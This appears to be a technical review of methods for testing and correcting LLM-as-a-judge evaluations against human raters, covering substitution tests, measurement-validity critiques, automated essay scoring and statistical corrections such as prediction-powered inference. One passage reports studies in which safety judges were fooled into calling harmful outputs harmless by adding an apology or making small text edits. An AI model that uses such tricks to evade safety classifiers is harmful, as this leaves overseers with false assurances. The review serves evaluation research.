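AltRA-Test is much better than the leave-one-out test at rejecting a judge that flips a coin. When human agreement is 0.28 and picks of A and B are balanced, a coin falls within the leave-one-out test's margins for skilled raters and experts, but AltRA-Test would reject it. At that level of human agreement, AltRA-Test permits a shortfall of about 5 percentage points in raw agreement, compared with the 10 to 20 that Calderon and colleagues recommend.

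Pooling the raters can, however, let a poor judge pass. Suppose Ana and Ben agree well, with a kappa of 0.6, while Carla votes at random and has a kappa of zero with each of them. Their average agreement is 0.2, just enough to meet the recommended minimum. A judge has a kappa of 0.15 with Ana and with Ben, and zero with Carla. Its average is 0.10 and the cut-off is 0.08, so it passes if there are enough pairs, although it is far worse than two of the three people. The leave-one-out test would reject this judge at a margin of 0.1, because it falls 11 percentage points short of Ana and of Ben and beats only Carla, but would pass it at a margin of 0.15. A judge can also pass on a whole pool of raters and fail with one demographic group in it.

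### Judges that raise agreement

If a judge's agreement with people on MultiPref were 0.45, the mixed panel's alpha would be about 0.39, well above the human 0.28. AltRA-Test would pass this judge because it is a non-inferiority test, in which only a fall in agreement counts against the judge. An equivalence test would reject the same judge because the rise of 0.11 exceeds the margin of 0.072. With a large sample and c at 0.1, the two kinds of test accept the following judges.

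| Agreement between people | Margin | Non-inferiority: judge's agreement with people | Equivalence: judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.072 | above 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.39 |
| 0.60 | 0.040 | above 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | above 0.885 | 0.885 to 0.915 |

Omar and colleagues choose non-inferiority because most evaluations need one verdict per item, and a judge that agrees with people more closely than they agree with one another appears to capture what they have in common. They recommend equivalence when the variation between people matters. For instance, a judge that always gives the popular answer would mislead a researcher who wants to know what share of users would prefer answer A. An unusually consistent judge also counts as a failure for He and colleagues, because they want the judge to imitate individual people, including their inconsistencies.

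Omar and colleagues' test accepted simulated judges that were more accurate than the raters in 98.4% of runs. When they added the upper limit and kept c at 0.1, it accepted such judges in 3.0% of runs. Failing an equivalence test therefore does not show that a judge is worse than people. Equivalence also takes far more data to establish. Even with c raised to 0.125, a judge exactly as noisy as the human raters passed in 7% of runs with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

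Han and colleagues classify each judge instead of choosing between the two standards. They convert a judge's kappa to a z-score, its distance from the human average in standard deviations. Of their 54 judges, 27 reached the top tier, where those with z-scores above 1 are labelled "super-consistent" and the others "human-like". Judges with nearly equal kappas can get different labels because the human average used for comparison changes depending on which judge is in the group. GPT-4.5, with a kappa of 0.806, is human-like, while the open model bagel-34b, with 0.804, is super-consistent.

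### Checks against a known answer

Omar and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether their test favours judges that are more accurate than the people they replace. Each item's true label was one of four. Each simulated rater gave the true label with a fixed probability and otherwise picked a label at random, with common labels more likely. Omar and colleagues varied the probability of a random pick from 0.1 to 0.5, separately for the people and the judge, which gave ten settings with a better judge, ten with a worse one and five with an equal one.

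With 200 items and c at 0.1, better judges passed in 98% of runs and worse ones in about 1%. With 100 items, better judges passed in 88%. The pass rate for worse judges reached 5% only when c was near 0.135. Omar and colleagues chose the default of 0.1 from these results. They are a firmer basis than the pass rates of real models, which helped to set the margins of the leave-one-out test, but neither can determine how much loss is acceptable.

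The low pass rate for worse judges also depends on the sample size. In this simulation, the chance-corrected agreement between two raters is the product of their probabilities of not picking at random. If the people's noise is 0.4 and the judge's is 0.5, people agree with one another at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and with the judge at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The cut-off is 0.264, so the judge is within the margin. It passed in 8% of runs with 200 items, and with enough items it would pass almost every time. The same is true when the noise levels are 0.3 and 0.4, though the judge is closer to the cut-off. A test with thousands of items may therefore pass some judges that are less accurate than people.

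Pairwise verdicts without ties are harder to test than the four-label items, because two raters picking between A and B often match by chance. With only two labels, better judges passed in 82% of runs at 200 items and in fewer runs at 100. The rule of thumb that about 100 items is enough is therefore too optimistic for these verdicts.

Omar and colleagues ran AltRA-Test, the leave-one-out test and a one-sided version of He and colleagues' test on the same simulated data, varying the margin of each. When the tests accepted worse judges at the same rate, and that rate was below 5%, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better judges. The difference was largest with few items, perhaps because AltRA-Test pools all the raters into one statistic. Omar and colleagues designed both AltRA-Test and this comparison, and adapted one of the other tests for it. Three of them, Calderon, Reichart and Dror, also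 created the leave-one-out test, so they had no obvious reason to treat it unfairly, but independent researchers have yet to confirm the result. The simulations also assume a single correct answer for each item, which many preferences lack, although Omar and colleagues varied the kinds of error, including errors that the judge and raters share.

On real data, AltRA-Test and the leave-one-out test at a margin of 0.1 disagreed on 26 of 94 combinations of judge and dataset, although they accepted similar numbers overall, 44 and 42. On EPIC, a set of texts labelled for irony, AltRA-Test accepted nine of 11 judges and the leave-one-out test accepted none. On DICES-350, which concerns the safety of chatbot conversations, AltRA-Test accepted four and the leave-one-out test accepted nine. These datasets have no answer key, so nobody can say which test was right.

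CIFAR-10H consists of photographs that people sorted into ten categories, such as types of animal and vehicle, and each photograph has a verified label. On the 300 photographs in the experiment, the average person was right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

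This is good evidence that the test can track accuracy, but it comes from an easy case. People agreed on the photographs at 0.88, so the margin was only 0.012 and a judge could be only slightly worse and still pass. The 45 combinations are also less varied than one might expect from their number. All eight that passed used one of three Google Gemini models, because no other model brought the mixed panel's agreement above 0.84. And in a dataset where people are nearly always right, agreeing with them is almost the same as being accurate.

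### Results on 20 datasets

The real-world experiments covered text, images, audio and video, with up to 300 items per dataset. The 18 models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, two smaller Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and 11 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Not every model could process every kind of input, which left 201 judge-dataset pairs.

Judges passed in 71 of the 201 pairs (35%) with the default prompt, which asks the model to reason before answering. They passed in 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because Omar and colleagues picked the best prompt on the same items they used for the test.

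The dataset affected the results more than the choice of judge did. Every model passed on CEBaB's restaurant ratings, where mixed panels agreed more closely than all-human ones. With the default prompt, no model passed on ratings of hate speech, persuasiveness, loneliness or the quality of image captions. Human agreement on the intensity of loneliness was 0.90, but agreement fell to 0.61 with the best judge on the panel. Judges also failed where human agreement was low. On persuasiveness, human agreement was only 0.31, and no mixed panel exceeded 0.18.

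In 49 of the 71 passes, the mixed panel had higher agreement than the all-human panel. Omar and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is a better choice than another person from the same pool. This is true if the aim is to predict the pool's shared opinion, but as with the majority vote, higher agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. In four other cases, the judge maintained or raised agreement but failed the test because the result was too uncertain.

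### The pairwise datasets

Five of the 20 datasets record which of two outputs people prefer. MultiPref uses a five-point scale for the strength of the preference, and the other four record only the choice. The table gives the panel's alpha for each of the five. The margin and random-label columns come from the formulas above.

| Dataset | What people compared | Human panel | Lowest value within the margin | With random labels | With the judges, default prompt | Judges that kept or raised agreement |
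|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Text answers | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.12 to 0.33 | 3 of 11 |
| T2I-DPO | Generated images | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.15 | 5 of 10 |
| Vibe-Arena | Web landing pages | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.14 | 3 of 10 |
| T2V-Preference | Generated videos | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.08 | 4 of 5 |
| TTS-Preference | Synthetic speech | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.12 to 0.02 | 3 of 7 |

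With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on four of the 20 datasets. Three of those (persuasiveness, loneliness and image captions) are not pairwise, so it must have passed on at least four of the five pairwise sets. But on every pairwise set except MultiPref, random labels would also be within the margin, given enough items, so a pass on those four is weak evidence that the judge can recognize the better output.

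MultiPref is the only one of the five pairwise datasets that meets the recommended minimum agreement of 0.2. Agreement between people on it is 0.28. The three Gemini models kept or raised the panel's agreement, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest at 0.33. The two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24, which is within the margin but corresponds to agreement of about 0.22 between the models and people. With four small open models, the panel's agreement fell below 0.21, so they could not pass. The case for using AltRA-Test on pairwise verdicts therefore depends heavily on one dataset, in which people could say how strongly they preferred an answer. Omar and colleagues did not compare their test with rival tests on any of the five datasets, because none met the rival tests' requirements.

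## The case that agreement is not validity

Substitution tests only compare a judge's picks with people's picks. Critics who draw on measurement theory, the study of how to turn abstract qualities into scores, object that this is the wrong kind of evidence. They treat the judge as a measuring instrument, which is valid if its readings change when the quality under study changes and otherwise stay the same. A judge can match people's picks on every pair in a sample without meeting this condition, because good answers usually share other features. They may be longer, tidier or more confident, and a judge that responds only to one of those features will agree with people for as long as that feature coincides with quality.

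Chehbouni and colleagues connect this objection to the difference between random and systematic errors. Random errors make results vary between repetitions, which reduces reliability. Systematic errors, such as a steady preference for long answers, reduce validity, and repeating the measurement does not reveal them.

### What a pick leaves out

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A says to eat it within a day. Answer B, which is three paragraphs long, allows two weeks. Ana, the human rater, picks A because following B could make someone ill. The AI judge also picks A, but only because it is shorter. The test counts this as agreement. If the researcher changes "a day" in answer A to "a month", Ana switches to B, while the judge stays with A because it is still shorter.

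Suppose a judge always picks the shorter answer, and the correct answer is the shorter one in 90 of 100 pairs. The judge would agree with a perfectly accurate rater on those 90 pairs and would probably pass a substitution test, even though correctness did not affect any of its picks.

A pick records neither the reason for a preference nor its strength. Ana's vote against the unsafe answer counts the same as a vote against an answer with a spelling mistake. Two judges can therefore have the same agreement rate even if one misses only spelling mistakes and the other misses only dangerous advice.

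A pick also can't record that both answers are bad. After the edit, Ana chooses B because it is less dangerous, but her vote looks the same as if she thought B was good. Allowing ties helps only partly, because a tie could mean that both answers are excellent or that both are dangerous.

An explanation from the judge may restore some of this information if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the verdict. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed assessed whether explanations were coherent or stable, but never whether they were faithful.

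### Four assumptions behind the use of AI judges

Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed how researchers justify AI judges and identified four assumptions: that a judge can stand in for human judgment, is a capable evaluator, makes evaluation scalable, and saves money.

The usual evidence for the first assumption is that the judge's scores correlate with human scores. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity, which is agreement with another accepted measure of the same quality. This agreement is useful evidence only if the other measure is valid, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings usually are. Researchers often define their criteria vaguely or not at all, so raters interpret them differently.

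The AI judge may not be given the same question as the human raters. In SummEval, the summary dataset from the leave-one-out experiments, human raters scored five summaries at a time from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that used AI judges to rate the fluency of these summaries. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale of 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. The third gave no definition and had the judge give either a pairwise choice or a score out of 10.

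Chehbouni and colleagues question the assumption that models are capable judges. They cite evidence that models apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. A fluency score that partly measures relevance lacks discriminant validity, meaning that it does not separate the two qualities. They also argue that a model that is weak at a task, such as mathematics, may be a less valid judge of that task.

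The scalability assumption leads developers to use judges in training as well as evaluation. When related models generate the training data and judge the results, the judge may favour the trained model for its familiar style. Safety judges, which classify outputs as harmful or harmless, are a clearer case of measuring the wrong thing. Chehbouni and colleagues cite one study in which adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could make a judge call it harmless, and another in which judges misclassified up to 100% of harmful outputs after small changes to the text.

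They accept that AI judges are generally cheaper than people but argue that researchers overlook other consequences, including lost income for crowd workers, energy use and social bias. They compare AI judges to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which researchers praised as cheap and scalable before the quality of its data declined.

This position paper reports no new experiments, and much of its evidence concerns models that are now several generations old. Its argument about cost is separate from validity, since a judge could measure quality perfectly and still put people out of work. The first assumption matters most for substitution tests, because they all use human picks as the standard.

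### Consistent verdicts that depend on the order

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest recent study of the gap between reliability and validity. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The answer pairs came from MT-Bench; JudgeBench, whose labels mark which answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, whose pairs each contain a preferred and a rejected answer. They ran most of the judges several times on the same pairs and swapped the order of the answers.

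The table shows results for six judges. The first column of figures gives the share of repeated verdicts on MT-Bench that matched the judge's most common verdict. The next two give the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changed the verdict. The kappas measure agreement with the labels in each collection.

| Judge | Repeats that match | Changed by swap, MT-Bench | Changed by swap, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
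|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.406 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.437 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.2% | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.511 | 0.841 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, but on MT-Bench its verdict depended on the order of the answers in almost a fifth of pairs. With ties excluded, it still matched the human votes 81% of the time, the same rate at which people matched one another on the first turn in Zheng and colleagues' study. The two figures cover different comparisons, but they show that a judge can have a strong order effect and still reach human-level agreement.

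A researcher can correct for this particular error by running each pair in both orders and accepting only verdicts that survive the swap. The strongest judges also had little trouble with order. (Norman and colleagues report a separate measure of position bias, which is 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. It is hard to interpret, because if the judge never called a tie, changing 18.9% of verdicts could produce a bias of only about 0.095.)

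The last two columns are better evidence for the critics. The 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, where the labels are correct answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were almost equal on MT-Bench, at 0.451 and 0.457, but far apart on JudgeBench, at 0.309 and 0.606. Agreement with people's preferences therefore showed almost none of GPT-5.4's advantage in recognizing correct answers. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the reasoning that several models normally do before answering, so these judges might do better in ordinary use.

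Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Most of this gap seems to come from how they treated ties, although they attribute it to chance. They left out pairs that people called ties when they calculated raw agreement, but apparently included them in kappa. If agreement expected by chance is one third, as they assume, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included.

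Some reliability statistics do not describe the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of checklist items, but on the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free ones. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68.

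A judge can also be reliable without agreeing with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) found that three model judges rated legal reasoning consistently but aligned only weakly with three trained law students. A substitution test with enough cases could detect such a judge, but it cannot detect one that matches people for the wrong reasons. Critics therefore want a test that changes the answers themselves.

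### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the quality unchanged, and it must change when a small edit changes the quality. They measure each condition as a share of edits:

S = share of quality-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

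R = share of quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes

A high S alone proves little, because a judge that gives every answer the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0. The scores are reversed for a judge that changes its verdict after any edit. Chen and colleagues argue that most research on judges' biases has examined only the condition that S measures, by checking whether a change in length, format or order alters a verdict that should stay the same.

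The experiment concerns one quality, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits to the sentences broadened the claim, for instance by changing "this basin" to "all basins". Others made it more certain, for instance by deleting "may". A third group changed only the format, word order or formality. One model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them.

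Three people then compared the two versions of each sentence, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. Human review matters here because a model choosing the edits might share the judges' blind spots. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if at least two of the three people agreed that it had its intended effect, which left 246 of 288 quality-changing edits and 96 of 190 neutral ones.

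Seven judges from different developers scored the sentences, which came from four domains. Chen and colleagues used a cut-off to turn the scores into verdicts, and compared the judges at cut-offs that gave each an S of at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes in quality.

| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
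| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses (neutral) | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal (neutral) | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting (neutral) | 2.9% |

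All seven judges responded more to changes in what a claim covers than to changes in how certain it sounds, by an average of 12 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an R of 0.561 and an S of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout had an R of only 0.093.

The 0.945 average is less informative than the 0.319. It is high partly because Chen and colleagues chose cut-offs that guaranteed at least 0.90. A looser cut-off would tend to raise R and lower S, so 0.319 describes how responsive the judges are when they are required to be very stable. The 0.945 also does not reflect any bias from length, the best-known source of bias, because Chen and colleagues had to exclude both kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence. The annotators could not agree on whether the extra words changed the claim.

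The experiment also does not show that current judges would miss two thirds of the flaws in ordinary pairwise evaluation. The judges were small or inexpensive models, and Chen and colleagues do not report results for each domain. The judges also scored sentences instead of choosing between two versions, and a change is probably easier to spot when the judge sees both. The abstract states that prompting for accuracy affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but the body of the paper lists this effect as not measured. The experiment does establish the critics' main point, that a judge can be very stable and still respond weakly to the quality it is judging.

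Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2 and paired each preferred answer first with an exact copy and then with a rejected answer of similar length. They tested two Qwen models, each with neutral and with strict instructions. Neither model ever preferred one copy to the other under either set of instructions. The models chose the preferred answer over the rejected one on 82% and 87% of pairs with neutral instructions, but on only 59% and 79% with strict ones. Both strict results missed the researchers' standard, which required the lower confidence bound to reach 75%. Ties counted as misses, so some of these failures may reflect caution rather than wrong choices.

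A judge can also do well on average and still be weak at a specific task. In a further test on 485 questions, another Qwen model met both standards overall, but with strict instructions it chose the preferred answer on only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested precise instruction following.

### The precedent of automated essay scoring

Testing companies faced a similar dispute when they began to score essays by computer. Williamson, Xi and Breyer's *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012) sets out the rules of the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE admissions test. Machine–human agreement had to reach a weighted kappa of 0.70 and could be no more than 0.10 below human–human agreement. (A weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.) The second rule resembles a substitution test with a margin of 0.10, but it compares two estimates without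 requiring statistical evidence that the true shortfall is within the margin.

Critics replied that the machine was measuring something other than good writing. Ellis Page's early scoring program, developed in the 1960s, used countable features such as length, which he openly described as approximations of the qualities that matter to readers. Decades later, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and students wrote a program that turned a few keywords into fluent nonsense. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks.

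Perelman's experiment shows how a machine can agree closely with people and still measure the wrong thing. Real students rarely write long, grammatical nonsense, so a sample of their essays contains few cases that would separate fluency from sense. However, the 2012 framework combined agreement with checks on whether the features behind the score matched the purpose of the test, and whether machine scores were related to other measures of ability in the same way as human scores.

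Language models process far more of an essay's meaning than those programs did, so the programs' failures are not evidence about today's judges. But those failures do show that a substitution test on a sample of typical answers can miss a flaw that becomes serious once someone writes, or trains a model to write, answers that exploit it.

### How far the defenders' reply goes

Defenders of substitution tests can answer that a thermometer can be wrong because temperature does not depend on anyone's opinion, but there may be no fact about which of two poems is better beyond what readers prefer. Both Calderon and colleagues and Omar and colleagues base their tests on this premise. If the aim is to predict which answer people similar to the raters will pick, the judge's agreement with the raters on new pairs is direct evidence of its validity.

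This reply also changes how to interpret some apparent biases. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer in MT-Bench from surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The best program matched 67.4% of people's votes, while random picking would match 50%. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with each other 81% of the time when ties were excluded, so surface features cover about half the gap between chance and human agreement. These features may be biasing the voters, or people may simply like answers that have them, perhaps because longer answers often contain more useful information. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations. If the judge is meant to predict what people prefer, favouring longer answers as people do is correct.

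But researchers often want to conclude something stronger, such as that one chatbot is more accurate or gives safer advice. Accuracy and safety do not depend on which answer raters prefer. In the rice example, two weeks is unsafe even if every rater prefers answer B. Raters do not always treat their own first pick as final either. Some MT-Bench raters were willing to change theirs after seeing GPT-4's judgment. Persuasion may explain some of these changes, but a rater who realizes that they missed an error is using a standard other than their original preference.

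Defenders can also reply that a substitution test is meant to show only parity with human raters, who may overlook the same edits as the judge. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, annotators saw both versions side by side, and the researchers discarded any edit whose effect most annotators did not confirm. No separate group of people scored the sentences as the judges did, so we don't know whether people would have done much better than 0.319.

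This objection to the experiment is fair, but agreement still does not establish validity. A substitution test can show that a judge agrees with the other raters as well as a person does, but two raters with equal agreement can differ in how well they respond to errors. Ana and the judge that prefers short answers could both match the other raters on 90% of pairs, yet only Ana would react when the safe advice became dangerous. If people and the judge miss the same errors, replacing one with the other may not make the verdicts any worse, but then neither's verdicts support a claim about quality.

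### What would settle a given case

The researcher first has to say what the verdicts are for. If the question is which answer a certain group of people would choose, the defenders are right, and a substitution test with raters from that group and a suitable margin addresses it directly. If the verdicts are meant to measure accuracy, safety or another specific quality, the researcher needs evidence beyond people's picks.

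The most direct way to test validity is to have both the judge and the human raters mark items with known answers. In Zhu's study, the judge accepted 10.4% of checklist items that were absent from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. It was therefore consistently too lenient, which the internal-consistency statistic could not show. Known answers also show whether the human raters are any more accurate than the judge.

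When there is no answer key, the researcher can make test pairs by editing answers. A useful set would include exact copies, pairs shown in both orders, edits that leave the quality unchanged, and small edits that damage it. One group of people should decide what effect each edit has, and a second group should then rate the pairs under the same conditions as the judge. The researcher can then compare the judge's S and R with the second group's, setting a margin for each measure as in a substitution test.

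Suppose people respond to 80% of the damaging edits on 200 pairs. A judge that responds to 32% is clearly worse. If it responds to 75%, the difference has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the two sets of results are independent, so the sample is too small to tell whether the judge matches people or is 10 points worse. The acceptable shortfall depends on the harm a wrong result could cause. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) covers this harm in its list of 45 questions for researchers who use AI judges.

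The edits should cover each kind of flaw that matters for the conclusion, because a judge's success in detecting one kind does not mean it will detect another. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the judges responded to "some" becoming "all" more than twice as often as to the loss of a word like "may".

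## The case for keeping human raters and correcting the judge

Supporters and critics of substitution tests both ask whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Kim and other statisticians think many studies can avoid this question. The judge rates every pair, people rate a random subset, and the researcher uses the subset to work out how far off the judge's overall result is. A biased judge is acceptable as long as the researcher can measure and remove the bias.

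Kim also objects to wasting human ratings. Researchers often collect them to validate a judge, then report only the judge's ratings, even though the human ratings could have contributed to the result.

### A two-stage design

In Kim's design, the judge first rates all the items. The researcher then picks some of them at random, with known probabilities, for people to rate. The aim is to estimate the average rating that people would give all the items.

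Kim uses a doubly robust estimator, a method from the statistics of missing data. For every item, the estimator predicts the human rating from the judge's rating. If a person also rated the item, it adds the difference between the actual and predicted ratings, multiplied by the number of items the rated item represents (ten, if people rate one item in ten). The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the sampling probabilities are right. The researcher sets the probabilities, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

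The number of human ratings needed depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. Suppose a study without a judge would need 200 human ratings. If R² is 0.70 and the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings give the same precision. Further judge ratings have diminishing returns, because the number of human ratings needed cannot fall below 200 × (1 − R²), or 60.

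An R² of 0.70 is a lot to expect from pairwise verdicts. For two evenly matched systems and a judge that errs equally in both directions, R² is (2a − 1)², where a is the judge's agreement with people. The judge would have to match people on about 92% of pairs to reach 0.70. GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench, with ties excluded, corresponds to an R² of only 0.49, and the study would then need about 107 human ratings rather than 65. Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot study, and Kim warns that overestimating it leads them to collect too few ratings. If a researcher plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.49, the 65 ratings combined with the judge's verdicts give the precision of about 124 human ratings alone, not 200.

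People can also rate more of the items on which the judge is weak. In one example, Kim divides 1,000 items into two equal groups, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The design that needs the fewest human ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all, in place of 200. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 by the same formula, so the saving is modest. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons is 12.9%.

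### Correcting a win rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the judge's error rates. Let q₁ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks A when people prefer A, and q₀ the share on which it picks B when people prefer B. If people prefer A on a share θ of all pairs, the judge will pick A on

observed = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term counts the pairs on which the judge rightly picks A, and the second counts those on which it picks A by mistake. Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

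θ = (observed + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires q₀ + q₁ > 1, which means the judge does better than guessing.

Suppose people prefer A on 45% of 4,000 pairs, q₁ is 0.90 and q₀ is 0.75.

| | People prefer A | People prefer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 1,620 | 550 | 2,170 |
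| Judge picks B | 180 | 1,650 | 1,830 |
| Total | 1,800 | 2,200 | 4,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 3,270 pairs, or about 82%, slightly more often than people agreed with one another on MT-Bench when ties were excluded. But it picks A in 54% of pairs, and so ranks the wrong system first, because it makes 550 errors in A's favour and only 180 in B's. The correction gives A a win rate of (0.5425 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.2925 / 0.65 = 0.45.

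### When the correction is worse than human labels alone

In practice the researcher doesn't know q₀ and q₁ and has to estimate them from pairs that people have labelled. This adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected win rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed win rate, n is the number of pairs that only the judge rates, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled pairs on which people prefer B and A. Dividing by the square of q₀ + q₁ − 1 makes the uncertainty grow quickly as the judge gets closer to guessing.

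Suppose people label 400 more pairs in the example, preferring A on 180 and B on 220. The corrected win rate then has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The judge's uncorrected result has a standard error of only 0.8 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 56% and misses the true value. However, the 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is smaller than that of the corrected win rate. Even running the judge on an unlimited number of pairs would only reduce the corrected win rate's standard error to 2.9 points.

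Lee and colleagues work out when their correction estimates the win rate more precisely than human labels alone. If the two systems are evenly matched and the judge is equally accurate whichever one people prefer, the judge has to agree with people on more than about 85% of pairs. At 90% agreement, the correction is more precise whenever the true win rate is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B, an early open model, and other models. None was accurate enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was accurate enough.

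The corrected intervals can be reliable but too wide to separate systems of similar quality. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a tenth of the pairs, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's win rate for A without needing separate error rates. It takes that rate on the unlabelled pairs and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated it on the labelled ones. In the example, the judge would typically pick A on 217 of the 400 labelled pairs and people would pick A on 180, so the judge overstates A's win rate by 37 pairs in 400, or 9.25 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 54.25%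 on the unlabelled pairs gives 45%.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human result and uses the judge to check whether the labelled pairs are typical. Suppose people prefer A on 43% of the labelled pairs, while the judge picks A on 52.25% of those pairs and 54.25% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample probably contains too few pairs on which A is better, so PPI++ raises the human figure by a fraction of the 2-point difference. The best fraction here is 0.59, which gives about 44.2%. If the judge's picks were unrelated to people's, the fraction would be zero and the human result would not change.

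The table shows what each method would report on average with 400 labelled pairs and 4,000 unlabelled ones.

| Method | Average estimate of A's win rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 54.25% | 0.8 |
| Human labels alone | 45% | 2.5 |
| Correction by error rates | 45% | 3.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 45% | 2.2 |
| PPI++ | 45% | 2.0 |

The correction by error rates does worst of the four unbiased methods because it uses the labelled pairs only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't also use them to estimate directly how often people prefer A.

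In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction by error rates, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, of which they treated a random tenth as labelled. In several comparisons, the judge's uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The average interval was 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the correction by error rates, 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

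The paper reports no interval from the human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision in this experiment. Both judges were weak on these pairs. For Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3-235B, q₀ + q₁ was only 1.14 for each, and guessing would give 1.

### Why the savings are limited

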